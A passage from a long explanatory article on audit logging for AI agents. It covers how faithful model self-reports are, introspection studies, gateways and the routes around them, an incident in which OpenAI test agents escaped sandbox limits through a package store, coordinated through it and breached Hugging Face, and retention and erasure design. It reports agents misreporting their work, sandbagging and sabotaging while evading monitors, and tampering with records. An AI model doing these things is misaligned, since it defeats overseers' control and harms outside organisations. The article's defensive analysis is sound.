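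Later results are more encouraging. OpenAI found that Astra misrepresented its work a quarter as often as GPT-5.6 Sol on coding tasks chosen to provoke dishonest reports. When a task needed an unavailable search tool, Astra failed to mention the problem a tenth as often. These ratios show rapid progress between models, but they do not give the rate of false reports in everyday use.

Yang and colleagues point out that if developers train a model to report honestly by rewarding only the absence of false claims, the model can score well by claiming very little. They propose giving an evaluator three reports of the same work (one overstated, one accurate and one too cautious). The evaluator should give all three equal credit for the work, but only the accurate one should score well as a report.

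### Stated reasons and actual causes

A model's explanation of a decision is harder to check than its account of an action, because no tool call records a reason. Suppose the model refunds $900 and explains that the amount matches the order. The shop can test this explanation by rerunning the request without the line about management approval. If the model refunds $80, that line caused the larger refund, and the explanation left it out.

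Researchers use tests of this kind to judge whether an explanation is faithful, meaning it includes what drove the answer. Smyth and colleagues cite experiments from 2023 and 2025 in which models' written reasoning left out such causes. According to *Section 4a*, a secondhand summary of Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, researchers examined that model's internal activity while it was breaking rules. They regularly found signs of rule-breaking and concealment that did not appear in its written reasoning.

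Newer models are not clearly more reliable at recording their own activity. Astra made fewer false reports than Sol, but OpenAI also found that it had more control over its written reasoning and was less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform in an evaluation, and sometimes carry out sabotage tasks, without being detected. OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in the reasoning. It also stresses that these results come largely from tests that instructed the model to evade its monitors, and that Astra broke fewer safety restrictions than Sol overall.

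When a model's reasoning reveals less, other measurements become harder to interpret. On difficult security tasks, 43% of a sample of Sol's runs included speculation about contacting other agents, compared with fewer than 4% of Astra's. Astra could have been less inclined to contact them, or it could only have written about the idea less often. OpenAI also tested behavior directly, using a message board with planted instructions to misbehave. Sol followed the instructions in 52% of samples and Astra in none, so at least part of the improvement is real.

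### Experiments on introspection

If models could observe their own internal states, their explanations would deserve more weight. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether they can, using concept injection. The researchers add a pattern representing a particular concept to a model's internal activity, then ask the model about its internal state. Models can answer accurately, but only in some circumstances.

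*A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) sets out four conditions for calling such an answer introspective:

- The answer must describe the internal state correctly.
- It must depend on that state, so that changing the state would change the answer.
- The dependence must be internal. A model that notices something odd in its own earlier text is only reading, as anyone else could.
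- The answer must come from a representation of the state itself, and not from a direct translation of the state into words.

The third condition matters most for an activity log. If an agent explains an $80 refund by saying that the kettle cost $80, it may have inferred this from the order and its own tool call. The explanation could be correct, but Priya could have inferred it from the same two records.

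The experimental results are also narrower than the word "introspection" suggests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) discusses work by Lederman and Mahowald, who found that models can detect that something is unusual but often make up what it was. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's responses and internal activity carried information about which concept the researchers had injected, but does not claim that the model has a dedicated ability to monitor itself. All of these experiments concern changes that researchers made on purpose, so they do not settle whether a model can report the causes of an ordinary business decision.

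Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model often says in interviews that it cannot introspect reliably. This is itself a self-report, so it is weak evidence either way. Anthropic's tests are more informative. They showed that Opus 5 sometimes sounded certain of an answer when it was not, and did so more often than Anthropic had expected. A log that relied on the model's stated confidence would have missed those cases.

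Future models may become better at reporting their own reasons, and their place in the system doesn't prevent this. But a plausible false reason can look identical to a true one. To tell them apart, an auditor must experiment on the model, such as by running the request again without the suspected cause.

### Why investigators still want the model's account

A log without the model's own words would leave out useful evidence. The gateway can record that the agent asked for a $900 refund and that the rules blocked it. The model's written reasoning might contain the sentence "the email says management approved this", which would lead an investigator to the attack. Without that sentence, the investigator would have to read everything the agent had received and guess which part mattered.

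METR's investigators relied heavily on such text. They read what the agents had told one another in messages, and they learned from the written reasoning that agents had recognised the attack as outside their assigned tasks and joined it anyway. OpenAI's internal monitoring of Astra also covers the model's reasoning, along with its actions, and can alert a person who can stop the work.

The investigators also checked the message store against the transcripts. They picked 100 messages at random and looked in the transcripts for the action that had sent each one. From this they estimated that the agents in their collection were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. The comparison worked because the two records were separate.

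People could not read more than a thousand long transcripts in a few days, so METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse them, which added a second layer of reporting by a model. Sol often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reviewing. In one case, an agent had attached a harmless-sounding description to a malicious code change, and Sol's summary did not make clear that the description was deceptive. Another analysis reported nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. METR checked samples by hand but acknowledges that it had to rely substantially on the model.

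### Keeping the model's statements as labelled claims

The shop can keep the model's statements without treating them as records. The gateway writes the usage log, and whatever the model says about its work goes into a separate field marked as a claim. Each claim includes the number of the record it refers to. The gateway must mark the claims itself, because a model under an attacker's influence could otherwise mark its own statement as a record. Ganesan similarly labels local file edits so that readers know nothing independent confirms them.

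One of Yang and colleagues' cases shows why the separation is useful. An agent pushed a fix to a code repository and told its user that the production service was "deployed and healthy". The health result was real, but it described the previous version. In a log with labels, the case could look like this:

| Entry | Where it came from | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Production is "deployed and healthy" | The agent's report | Claim, contradicted |
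| The repository received the new fix | The push | Record |
| The service is healthy and runs an older version | The deployment result | Record |
| The old process is still running and the new build has not started | A later check | Record |

A user who read only the first line would think the fix was live. The other lines show that it wasn't, and that the mistake arose because the agent had attached a real result to the wrong version. The false claim should stay in the log because it is the best evidence of what the user had been told and of what another agent may have assumed when it took over the work.

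The label needs more than two values, because a claim can lack support without being false. In another case, an agent said that installing some packages had created a file. The records showed that the file was absent beforehand and that the installation succeeded, but nobody had looked for the file afterwards. Yang and colleagues accepted the claim because the installation normally creates that file, but their automatic checker flagged it. A log could mark each claim as supported, contradicted or unconfirmed, and a person could then decide whether to check the unconfirmed ones.

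Claims are easier to check if the agent includes the details Yang and colleagues recommend: the exact version each claim concerns, the conditions of any test, the record that supports the claim and anything still unverified. For the kettle, "refund completed" would become "the processor accepted an $80 refund for this order and returned a reference number; I have not confirmed that the money reached the customer". Priya could then look up the reference number herself.

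Software can do some of the comparing. FaithDetector, which Yang and colleagues built on GPT-6 Astra, checks a report against earlier records and flags claims they do not support. In a test on 2,356 claims, it caught 87% of the unfaithful ones, and 91% of the claims it flagged were unfaithful. The same model with a one-sentence instruction caught 60%. FaithDetector's verdicts are also model output, so they belong in the log as claims too.

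For decisions with consequences, the shop should use only the records. It should calculate the daily refund total from the processor's payments, and use Priya's role and the gateway's rules to decide whether she may approve a larger refund. The model's statements can help the shop decide where to look first. If the agent reports sending $80 and the processor has no such payment, Priya should trust the processor's record and find out why the agent was wrong. If the agent reports deleting a customer's details from a file on its own machine, and no other program recorded the deletion, the shop can only log the claim as unconfirmed.

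## Whether an outside layer sees every action

A gateway controls and records only the calls that reach it. If the shop's agent can send a refund to the payment processor by another path, the $100 limit doesn't apply, and the gateway's log won't show the refund, however well the log is protected. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026), a conceptual book without measurements, gives three conditions that must hold before an authorisation layer can guarantee anything. A working enforcement point must sit on every path by which an agent can act, the signing keys must be intact, and the action that runs must be identical to the one the layer checked. The first condition is the same as complete mediation, and real systems fail it in several ways.

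### Where actions escape the check

An outside layer can miss an action most simply when the agent has another tool that does the same job. Kodathala connected two agent programs to the aiAuthZ gateway but left their built-in shell, file and web tools switched on. The model carried out the sensitive action with the built-in tools and never used the gateway. It could do this without defeating any safeguard because the gateway appears to an agent as one more source of tools, and nothing required the model to use it.

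Shared infrastructure can also give agents a path to the outside that nobody has recognized. In OpenAI's research environment, many agents under test had no direct internet access, but they could install software from an internal package store, which fetched packages from outside on their behalf. OpenAI found that agents had used the store to reach the internet. A monitor on the agents' own connections would have shown traffic to an approved internal address.

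Permitted steps can add up to a forbidden result. Suppose the shop's records agent may read customer files but not send email, and its mail agent may send email but not read customer files. If both can use the same shared folder, the records agent can save a customer list there and the mail agent can send it out. Every call passes its own check. Kodathala acknowledges that neither aiAuthZ nor other systems that check calls one at a time prevent this.

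Agents at OpenAI combined permitted steps in much the same way. Any agent that could install packages could also leave notes in the store for other agents to find. According to METR, about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files there in five days.

Alarms that check each event separately have the same weakness. SANS's *SEC536*, a page for a course on testing AI systems, describes the attackers' reconnaissance as a series of weak signals, each too minor to escalate. For example, an alarm set to go off after ten failed logins from one machine would not go off if 500 short-lived machines each failed twice.

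The last gap is that a log may not match what happened. From 9 July, agents at OpenAI managed to place their own software image in the package store under a trusted image's name. A job that requested the trusted image could then have received the substitute, and a log of requests would have shown only the trusted name. OpenAI found no evidence that any other job ran the substitute.

METR found altered tool-call records in some transcripts, but OpenAI reports that no tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors use. METR and OpenAI may be referring to different logs.

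### The Hugging Face intrusion

Hugging Face hosts AI models and datasets for other organisations. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release on ExploitGym, which measures whether a model can exploit the software flaws it is given. OpenAI had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full ability. Some tasks were probably impossible, since 198 of the 898 have never been solved by any model. Agents with such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and guessed that Hugging Face might hold useful material. About 700 of them took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

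The dates below come mainly from OpenAI's report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | What agents did | What people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Reached the internet through the package store | Around this time, an OpenAI team saw notes between agents and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | Scanned the internal network | A monitoring tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run |
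| 4–5 July | Overloaded the package store | A new alert led responders to an administrator-level break-in, and they took the store offline |
| 8 July | Reached the internet again through the rebuilt store | The report mentions no alert |
| 11–13 July | Broke into Hugging Face's servers | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and cut off access |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack |
| 19 July | Took over more of OpenAI's research systems | A monitoring tool alerted OpenAI |
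| 20 July | | The two companies connected their investigations |

OpenAI staff had therefore seen part of the problem eight weeks before the company understood it. In June, the responders worked out that agents were using the package store as a message board and a route through the network. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation did not have to stop. After the July outage, the leaders responsible for incident response still did not realize that agents were coordinating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

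More logging would not have fixed that. OpenAI says the system it now uses to monitor models' reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. This is the company's own judgement in hindsight, and someone would still have had to stop the run. OpenAI now also expects staff to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a severe alert is false.

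Hugging Face noticed sooner. Agents first extracted confidential data from one of its servers early on Saturday 11 July, and the company cut them off on Monday. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits a detection system that uses language models to sort security alerts and connected several separate signals. Two days is still a long time at the speed agents work. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* lists 7,677 reconstructed actions for that Saturday alone, more than five a minute. Hugging Face has since improved its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

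The two companies had very different records. Hugging Face had its own server logs and recovered the agents' logs from a code sandbox they had used. By matching the two, it reconstructed about 17,600 actions, according to its technical timeline, quoted in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026). Yet when it disclosed the attack, Hugging Face did not know which model was behind it. The agents had used other Hugging Face users' login tokens, which they had found exposed on the internet, so the name on a token was little help in identifying who was using it.

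OpenAI had the agents' instructions, reasoning and tool calls, but when it contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, it was as a customer asking whether its own data was affected. Three days later, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with a third company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials, and its own investigation had found the same storage account and the network name of OpenAI's package store. Each company had evidence that the other needed, but they did not compare it and link their investigations until a week after the attack ended.

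Some of the activity is probably lost. METR estimates that its transcripts cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board, partly because resets of the agents' machines erased recent work. Agents also exchanged files in other places. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, the day after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that ran it. METR thinks it unlikely that the agents deleted or edited messages but cannot rule it out. METR also could not explain why a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment early on 12 July.

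Hugging Face deciphered most of the agents' encrypted commands. SANS says the responders had to sort through events mixed with the agents' monologues and with test code that looked like malware. The earliest warnings have had the least outside scrutiny. METR excluded everything before 26 June from its investigation and did not assess how OpenAI responded, so the account of what staff saw in May comes only from OpenAI.

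### Closing the other routes

Kodathala makes the operator responsible for ensuring that the agent cannot bypass aiAuthZ. The operator has to disable any built-in tool that overlaps with the gateway's, and aiAuthZ includes a program for checking the setup. It also includes the credential broker and a configuration that restricts the agent host's outbound network traffic. These measures partly compensate for one another. If someone forgets to disable a web tool, the network restriction can stop it from reaching the payment processor, and the tool could not issue a refund without the payment key. Neither the network restriction nor the credential broker would stop a forgotten file tool from deleting the agent's local files.

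Removing specific tools does little if the agent keeps a general tool that can replace them. An agent whose shell is left on for convenience can still read files, fetch web pages and send mail. An update to the agent software can also add a tool that isn't on the operator's list.

Closing network routes one at a time may not keep agents off the internet, as OpenAI found in July. After the outage, OpenAI removed the shared login from new jobs, blocked the parts of the package store that agents had exploited, and brought a rebuilt store online early on 6 July. Less than 48 hours later, agents were using the store to reach the internet again. OpenAI had fixed the known faults, but agents could still send requests to a service that had outside access.

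After 20 July, OpenAI removed the store from that environment entirely. It now restricts outbound traffic to approved destinations and enforces this around each sandbox and separately around the wider cluster, so that breaching one layer does not breach the other. It also prevents jobs from changing their own network boundaries. But agents need software packages for many tasks, and whatever now supplies them could become the next unnoticed path. OpenAI says it is isolating, restricting or replacing such services for this reason.

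Fake credentials can help reveal a path the operator missed. SANS recommends planting fake accounts, passwords and package stores, since agents cannot easily tell them from real ones. A legitimate job has no reason to use a fake password, so a single use is a strong signal, unlike the weak ones that fell below the alarm threshold. But these decoys catch only agents that use them, and the operator still needs a log to work out how the agent got there.

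### A test of separated duties

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) measured how much an outside layer catches and how much overhead it adds. Separation of duties is an old accounting rule that whoever requests a payment must not also approve it. Jing applies the rule to an agent's actions on a computer by dividing the work among four roles. A planner drafts an action, a policy gate approves or refuses it, an executor runs approved actions, and an auditor reviews the ledger. The agent cannot write to the files that contain the gate, its rules or the ledger.

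The design ties each approval to a fingerprint of the exact file that will run, and each approval works only once. An earlier version checked only the description of an action, so an agent could get approval for a harmless script, replace it and run the replacement. The ledger would still show a properly approved action. When Jing added a check of the file just before it ran, the share of attacks on the approval process that were blocked rose from 61.3% to 90.3%.

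The test had 313 cases. They consisted of 54 ordinary tasks, 74 openly dangerous operations, 122 attempts to disguise a forbidden command, 31 attacks on approvals and 32 deliberate faults, such as a missing policy file. Jing compared eight versions of the system, including these four:

| Version | Disguised attacks that got through | Ordinary tasks refused |
|---|---|---|
| No checks | 98.3% | 0% |
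| Rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 0% |
| Four roles, without a sandbox | 30.8% | 0% |
| Four roles and an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 11.1% |

The sandbox brought the last large improvement, cutting successful attacks from 36 out of 117 to 9. The rules missed many commands that named a protected file in an unusual way. A sandbox is harder to bypass because it acts when a program tries to open or change the file, however the command was written.

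The sandbox also accounts for all the lost usefulness. The gate approved every ordinary task, but the sandbox then blocked 6 of the 54 because their lists of folders the agent could use differed. Better configuration might recover some of these tasks. With so few cases, the true refusal rate could be from about 5% to 22%.

The 7.7% figure comes from a simulation of the sandbox. When Jing ran 94 of the disguised attacks against the real sandbox, 66 gave a usable result and 5 of those had an effect, a rate of 7.6%. The close match is partly luck, because the simulation also predicted five successes but none of them was among the five that occurred. In the clearest real escape, the agent deleted a file on another disk volume, and the system reported success with no sign that a rule had been broken.

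Jing's test setup also had an unnoticed path, a network share. During the first run without the sandbox, two attacks used it to reach the live installation and delete a protected file. A check after each case detected the change, and Jing restored the file and repeated the run without such attacks.

For comparison, Jing told three commercial models to seek approval before doing anything dangerous and tested them on a sample of the same cases. Claude Opus 5 let through 53 of 59 disguised attacks, and GPT-6 Astra let through all 59. Opus 5 failed to carry out only 1 of 30 ordinary tasks. Jing assumes that the agent approves its own requests, and so counts a request for confirmation as permission. The models might therefore do better in use if they asked a careful person first.

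When the system handled one action at a time, the ledger contained every decision, execution and outcome. When several programs wrote to it at once, records disappeared without an error. The ledger lost 9.66% of records with two writers, 21.93% with four and 31.32% with eight. Jing fixed this by letting only one program write at a time and forcing each record onto the disk before writing the next. The losses fell to zero in every repeated test, but each write took about 4.5 times as long.

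A long ledger also takes time to search. Jing expects a moderately busy system to accumulate 50,000 records within a month or two. With that many records, finding the oldest took 676 milliseconds and finding the newest took 164. A better search method cut the first time to 228 milliseconds and the second to less than one.

One person designed both the system and the test, and ran everything on a single Windows computer. The study also excludes agents that work together, so it provides no evidence about a message board like the one at OpenAI. Its findings about faults are more general. Jing found four defects in the system, all by running attacks rather than by reviewing the design. One defect made the gate refuse valid requests, which looked like strictness until a test showed that part of the program did not work.

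### Comparing independent logs

The payment processor's log covers every refund it paid, including any that bypassed the gateway. But it may identify only the credential that came with a request, as Hugging Face's logs did, so the shop needs the other logs to interpret it.

Suppose the logs of the agent, the gateway and the processor for one morning look like this:

| Refund | Agent's log | Gateway's log | Processor's log |
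|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Requested $80 | Allowed $80 | Paid $80 |
| 2 | Requested $45 | Allowed $45 | No record |
| 3 | Requested $60 | No record | Paid $60 |
| 4 | No record | Allowed $30 | Paid $30 |
| 5 | Requested $25 | Allowed $25 | Paid $250 |
| 6 | Requested $900 | Refused | No record |
| 7 | No record | No record | Paid $70 |
| Total without refusals | $210 | $180 | $490 |

Refunds 1 and 6 agree in all three logs. The gateway approved one and refused the other, and the processor's record confirms both results.

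Refund 2 has approval but no payment. The request may have been lost on the way to the processor, and the customer is probably still waiting. Priya can safely try again with the same identifier, even if the first request turns up late.

The processor paid refund 3, but the gateway has no record of approving that amount. This looks like a bypass, though the gateway may also have approved the refund and lost the record. If it lost records at the rate Jing measured with two writers, about 19 of every 200 properly approved refunds would look like this. If only the gateway has the payment key and the processor received that key, the gateway probably handled the call and failed to record it. A different key would suggest that the call took another route.

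Refund 4 is missing from the agent's log. A reset may have erased part of the session, as happened to many of the transcripts from OpenAI, or another program may have used the agent's identity. The gateway recorded which signed message it relied on, and Priya can say whether she sent it.

Refund 5 is the most expensive mismatch. The agent and the gateway both report $25, but that match is weak evidence because the gateway copied the amount from the agent's request. A program between the gateway and the processor may have changed the amount, or one of them may have misread the units. The shop has to recover $225 and inspect the exact request that the processor received.

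Neither the agent nor the gateway has a record of refund 7. An employee may have issued it by hand on the processor's website, which the shop's rules might allow. Otherwise, someone has a working payment credential, and the shop should replace it before investigating further.

The differences account for the whole gap between the gateway's total and the processor's:

180 − 45 + 60 + 225 + 70 = 490

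Comparing totals alone would not be enough. If refunds 2 and 3 had both been for $45, they would have cancelled out, and the shop would have missed an unpaid customer and a possible bypass. The shop needs to match the entries one by one, which is easiest when all three logs use the same identifier. Without a shared identifier, it has to match by time and amount, and it could confuse two $80 refunds made in the same minute.

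Matching also can't detect an action that no log records, which can happen when an agent reads a file on its own machine. Even when the logs match perfectly, a series of refunds may be unacceptable, so the shop still has to look for unusual totals, such as five refunds of $95 to the same card.

How often the shop compares the logs affects how much it can lose. If it compares them once a week, a program that had found a way around the gateway could repeat refund 3 for days. An hourly check would limit the loss to about an hour of refunds, but it would also flag payments still in progress, which someone would have to check again later.

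## How much to record, for how long, and who may read it

The shop could more easily explain a mismatch between its logs if every log contained the customers' emails, each prompt, the model's reasoning and the result of every tool call. But each log would then also contain home addresses, order histories and whatever else customers mentioned, and a thief who copied one log would have all of it. People who investigate incidents tend to want the full record, while people who worry about users' privacy want as little recorded as possible.

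### The case for more and the case for less

*EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that a log of inputs, outputs, tool calls, model versions and errors is not enough for high-risk work, because many serious failures come from breakdowns between people and the system, such as unclear roles or oversight that nobody exercised. Suppose a manager approves a $900 refund. An ordinary log shows the approval, but an investigator would also want to know whether the manager's screen displayed the email that prompted the request.

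July's attack on Hugging Face supports keeping fuller records, because a list of tool calls alone would not have shown METR that the agents knew they had left their assigned tasks.

One reason to record less is that users tell models about illnesses, debts and legal trouble, and some paste in passwords. Google's guidance for agent developers warns that logs may hold sensitive arguments and user inputs, which makes them targets that need their own protection. Courts can also force companies to keep data. In May 2025 a US court hearing a copyright suit by The New York Times ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT conversations that it would otherwise have deleted, including some that users had deleted themselves. Because a court can override a promise to delete data, not recording the data protects users more reliably than promising to delete it later.

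Some of the disagreement goes away when different kinds of systems are considered separately. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were running tests, and no customer was confiding in them, so a developer can keep full transcripts of such agents with little effect on users' privacy. Full transcripts of a support agent would affect privacy more, because it reads strangers' mail all day.

### What European law requires

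The EU AI Act contains the most specific binding duties. Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 12*). The log must help people notice when the system has become risky or has changed substantially, and support monitoring by both the provider that sells the system and the deployer that uses it. For most systems, the Act doesn't list which fields to record. According to the appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping*, that depends on the system's intended purpose and a risk assessment.

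Remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd against a watchlist, is the exception and has the Act's most detailed logging rule. Its logs must include at least the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. If a system checks 10,000 faces and finds two matches, the Act requires a record of those two faces but not of the other 9,998.

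Article 26 requires deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. The wording quoted by activeMind.legal mentions data protection law in particular, so privacy rules can override the six-month default. Article 16 requires providers to keep the logs they control, as Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* shows, and Article 19 sets the same six-month minimum for them.

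None of these duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the start to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for those covered by product safety law, such as AI in medical devices. The amendments took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026). A system on the market before the relevant date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. However, providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change. The rules probably don't cover the shop's refund agent, but they would cover a hiring agent at the same shop.

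The amended Act also lets the AI Office, the EU body that supervises some AI companies directly, order a company to keep any data the Office considers necessary for checking compliance. The Office's inspectors may copy records, and a company that ignores a retention order risks a fine. A shop or provider that deletes logs on a schedule therefore needs a way to suspend deletion for particular records.

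### What American and international guidance adds

Jing points to two controls in SP 800-53, the security catalogue of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Federal agencies have to apply the catalogue to their own systems, while private companies may choose to. AU-9 calls for protecting audit information, and the tools that produce it, from unauthorised access, modification and deletion. Even a perfect hash chain satisfies only part of AU-9, because the control covers reading as well as tampering. AC-5 calls for separating duties, which at the shop would mean that the employee who sets the refund limits does not also administer the log.

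NIST has so far mostly asked questions about agents. *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) sought comments until 2 April on a possible demonstration project. In the draft, NIST asks how agents can log "their actions and intent in a tamper-proof and verifiable manner" and how to tie an action back to a person's authorisation so that nobody can later deny it. A gateway can record actions and signed messages can identify Priya, but intent is harder to record because the only direct evidence of it is what the model writes about itself. The draft imposes no duties and, for now, does not cover agents from untrusted outside sources.

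An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to ten principles for managing agents, which are also advisory. Under the auditability principle, authorised parties should be able to reconstruct and verify an agent's decisions during and after its work. The accompanying advice favours a very full log, in which developers should capture the following: inputs, tool calls, parameters, outputs, outcomes, and the agent's reasoning, including rejected plans and the influence of retrieved text. Developers should also give users a way to inspect what an agent did on their behalf. The advice makes deployers, who know how sensitive the contents are, responsible for protecting the log and making any tampering evident.

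### Deleting a person from a log that nobody can edit

European data protection law gives people a right to have their personal data erased, with exceptions such as records that the law requires a company to keep. An append-only log seems to prevent erasure, because removing one record breaks the hash chain.

Kodathala avoids the conflict in aiAuthZ by separating content from the record of the decision. The gateway encrypts messages, arguments and results before storing them, and the chain covers only the decision and fingerprints of the content. When content passes its retention date, the gateway clears it, marks the row as redacted and adds a record of the redaction to the chain, which still verifies. But aiAuthZ encrypts everything under one master key, so anyone with that key can still read the content if an old backup holds it.

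Giving each person a separate key solves the backup problem. The gateway encrypts the content about a customer under that customer's key K, and chains the encrypted version:

cᵢ = E( K ; contentᵢ )  and  hᵢ = H( hᵢ₋₁ ‖ i ‖ mᵢ ‖ cᵢ )

Here mᵢ is the metadata, the part of the record that stays readable. An auditor needs cᵢ to check the chain but does not need to decrypt cᵢ. If the shop destroys K, every copy of cᵢ becomes unreadable at once, including copies in write-once storage that the shop cannot delete.

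Suppose Tom, the customer with the broken kettle, asks the shop to erase his data. The shop would proceed as follows:

1. It confirms that the request comes from Tom and that no open dispute or legal duty requires the content.
2. It copies anything its accountants must keep, such as the payment entry, into the accounts.
3. It destroys Tom's key, number 5519, and removes the entry that links this number to his name.
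4. It adds a record to the log that someone destroyed key 5519, with the time and the reason.
5. It checks the chain, which still verifies because no earlier record has changed.

| Part of the refund record | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Number and time | 4,102, at 10:02:14 UTC | Unchanged |
| Who asked | Priya | Unchanged |
| Action and decision | $80 refund, allowed under rules version 12 | Unchanged |
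| Customer | Key 5519, listed as Tom's | Key 5519, listed to nobody |
| Email, order number, card, processor's reference | Readable with the key | Unreadable |

An auditor can still confirm that the refund was under the $100 limit and include it in the daily total. The processor's reference belongs in the encrypted part because anyone with access to the processor's records could otherwise use it to find Tom.

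The remaining metadata can still identify Tom. A neighbour who knows that he received $80 that morning can pick out record 4,102 and then find every other record with key number 5519. A different random label on each record would break that link, as long as the shop deletes the list of labels along with the key. The shop can eventually discard old metadata too, by keeping a witnessed checkpoint, deleting everything before it and verifying later records from there.

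Destroying a key also does not erase copies of Tom's email in Priya's inbox or in a developer's debugging trace. If the shop keeps backups of its keys for seven days, the erasure is complete only after seven days. If an email concerns both Tom and his neighbour, and either should be able to erase it, the shop must encrypt it with one person's key and then encrypt the result with the other's. The law does not specify how to erase data, so regulators and courts decide whether destroying a key is enough.

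A dishonest employee could also exploit the procedure. The employee who sent $900 to a friend might have the friend request erasure, which would destroy the evidence of where the money went. Someone who does not issue refunds should therefore check the three logs for mismatches before approving an erasure.

### Fingerprints that reveal what they cover

Leaving a plain fingerprint in the readable part of the record could undo the erasure. Anyone can compute the SHA-256 fingerprints of likely values and look for a match, even though nobody can run SHA-256 backwards. A refund of up to $100 has only 10,000 possible amounts in cents, so a computer could quickly find the amount from a fingerprint of the amount alone.

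A 16-digit card number looks safer. But the first six digits identify the issuer, receipts often print the last four, and the final digit is a checksum of the others. That leaves six unknown digits and one equation they must satisfy:

10⁶ ÷ 10 = 100,000 possibilities

A single graphics card can make a billion guesses a second, so the search takes a ten-thousandth of a second. Combining fields increases the work, but perhaps not by enough. A six-digit order number and an amount in cents up to $100 give 10⁶ × 10⁴ = 10¹⁰ combinations, which would take ten seconds to try.

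The remedy is to generate a long random value s for each record and store H( s ‖ value ) instead. With 128 random bits, nobody can try every s. The shop keeps s in the encrypted part of the record, so an auditor with the key can check the fingerprint, and destroying the key makes s unreadable too. One secret shared by all records would be weaker, because anyone who held it could still guess values after an erasure.

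aiAuthZ takes a plain SHA-256 fingerprint of each message and keeps it after redaction. A long, unusual email is practically impossible to guess, but "Yes, go ahead" is easy. The gateway's QR receipts carry the same fingerprint, so someone who receives a forwarded receipt could test guesses about a short message without access to the log.

### Services built to keep nothing

Apple took the opposite approach in Private Cloud Compute, which it announced in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running publicly listed software can read it. A relay operated by another company forwards the request, which hides the phone's network address from Apple. The server answers the request and then deletes it. The server is designed without general-purpose logging, and only predefined measurements can leave it. Meta's Private Processing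 for WhatsApp and Google's Private AI Compute, both announced in 2025, also process requests in attested environments designed to prevent company staff from seeing inside.

Such a service still has to turn away people without an account, and it can do so without learning which account sent a request. Apple's design uses blind signatures. The phone chooses a random number m and disguises it with a second random number r. The service checks the account and signs the disguised number, and the phone then removes the disguise:

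b = m · rᵉ,  bᵈ = mᵈ · r,  mᵈ = bᵈ ÷ r

The numbers e and d are the public and secret halves of the service's key, and all arithmetic keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed number N. In a small example, N = 33, e = 3 and d = 7. With m = 5 and r = 2, the phone sends 7, the service returns 28, and the phone divides by 2 to get 14. Later the phone presents 5 and 14. The service confirms that the signature is genuine by checking that 14³ leaves a remainder of 5. The service has never seen either number before, so it cannot connect them to the account that sent 7.

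Some accounting is still possible. The service can enforce a quota by issuing each account at most, for example, 50 signed numbers a day, and it can charge for them when it issues them. It can prevent reuse by keeping a list of numbers already used. It can also publish total requests, error rates and the software it ran, and a filter inside the protected environment can refuse harmful requests and count the refusals.

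If a customer used the service to plan a break-in, nobody could later find the prompts or connect one day's requests with the next. Hugging Face's own logs would still have shown July's attack, but OpenAI needed stored records to recognise its agents as the source.

For an agent that acts on other systems, the loss is smaller. The shop could send its prompts to a private service that keeps nothing and still run every refund through its own gateway. The gateway and the payment processor would both record the $80 refund without needing the conversation. Those records wouldn't explain why the agent made a bad request, so the shop can keep its own encrypted transcript for a limited time.

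### How long to keep a log, and what it costs

Model providers' stated retention periods vary widely and change often, so any comparison needs a date. In late 2025, OpenAI's standard API terms allowed it to keep prompts and replies for up to 30 days to look for abuse, and approved customers could arrange for it to keep none. Anthropic kept consumers' conversations for up to five years if the consumer allowed training on them, and for 30 days otherwise. Google deleted activity in its Gemini app after 18 months by default. If users turned off activity saving, it kept chats for up to 72 hours, but chats that human reviewers had seen could remain for three years.

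A provider's 30-day copy cannot replace a deployer's own log. If a rejected job applicant complains after four months, the provider's copy is gone, but a log kept under Article 26 would still exist. Incidents can also take time to discover. OpenAI took about eight weeks after the first signs of one to find the link with Hugging Face, and under a 30-day rule the earliest records would have been deleted by then.

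Cost is a weak argument for short retention. Suppose the shop's agents handle 10,000 tasks a day. As before, each task involves five model calls that together send 40,000 tokens; it also includes four tool calls. Assume four bytes per token, 512 bytes per audit record, two records per tool call and a storage price of $0.02 per gigabyte per month. The table shows the cost of holding six months (183 days) of records.

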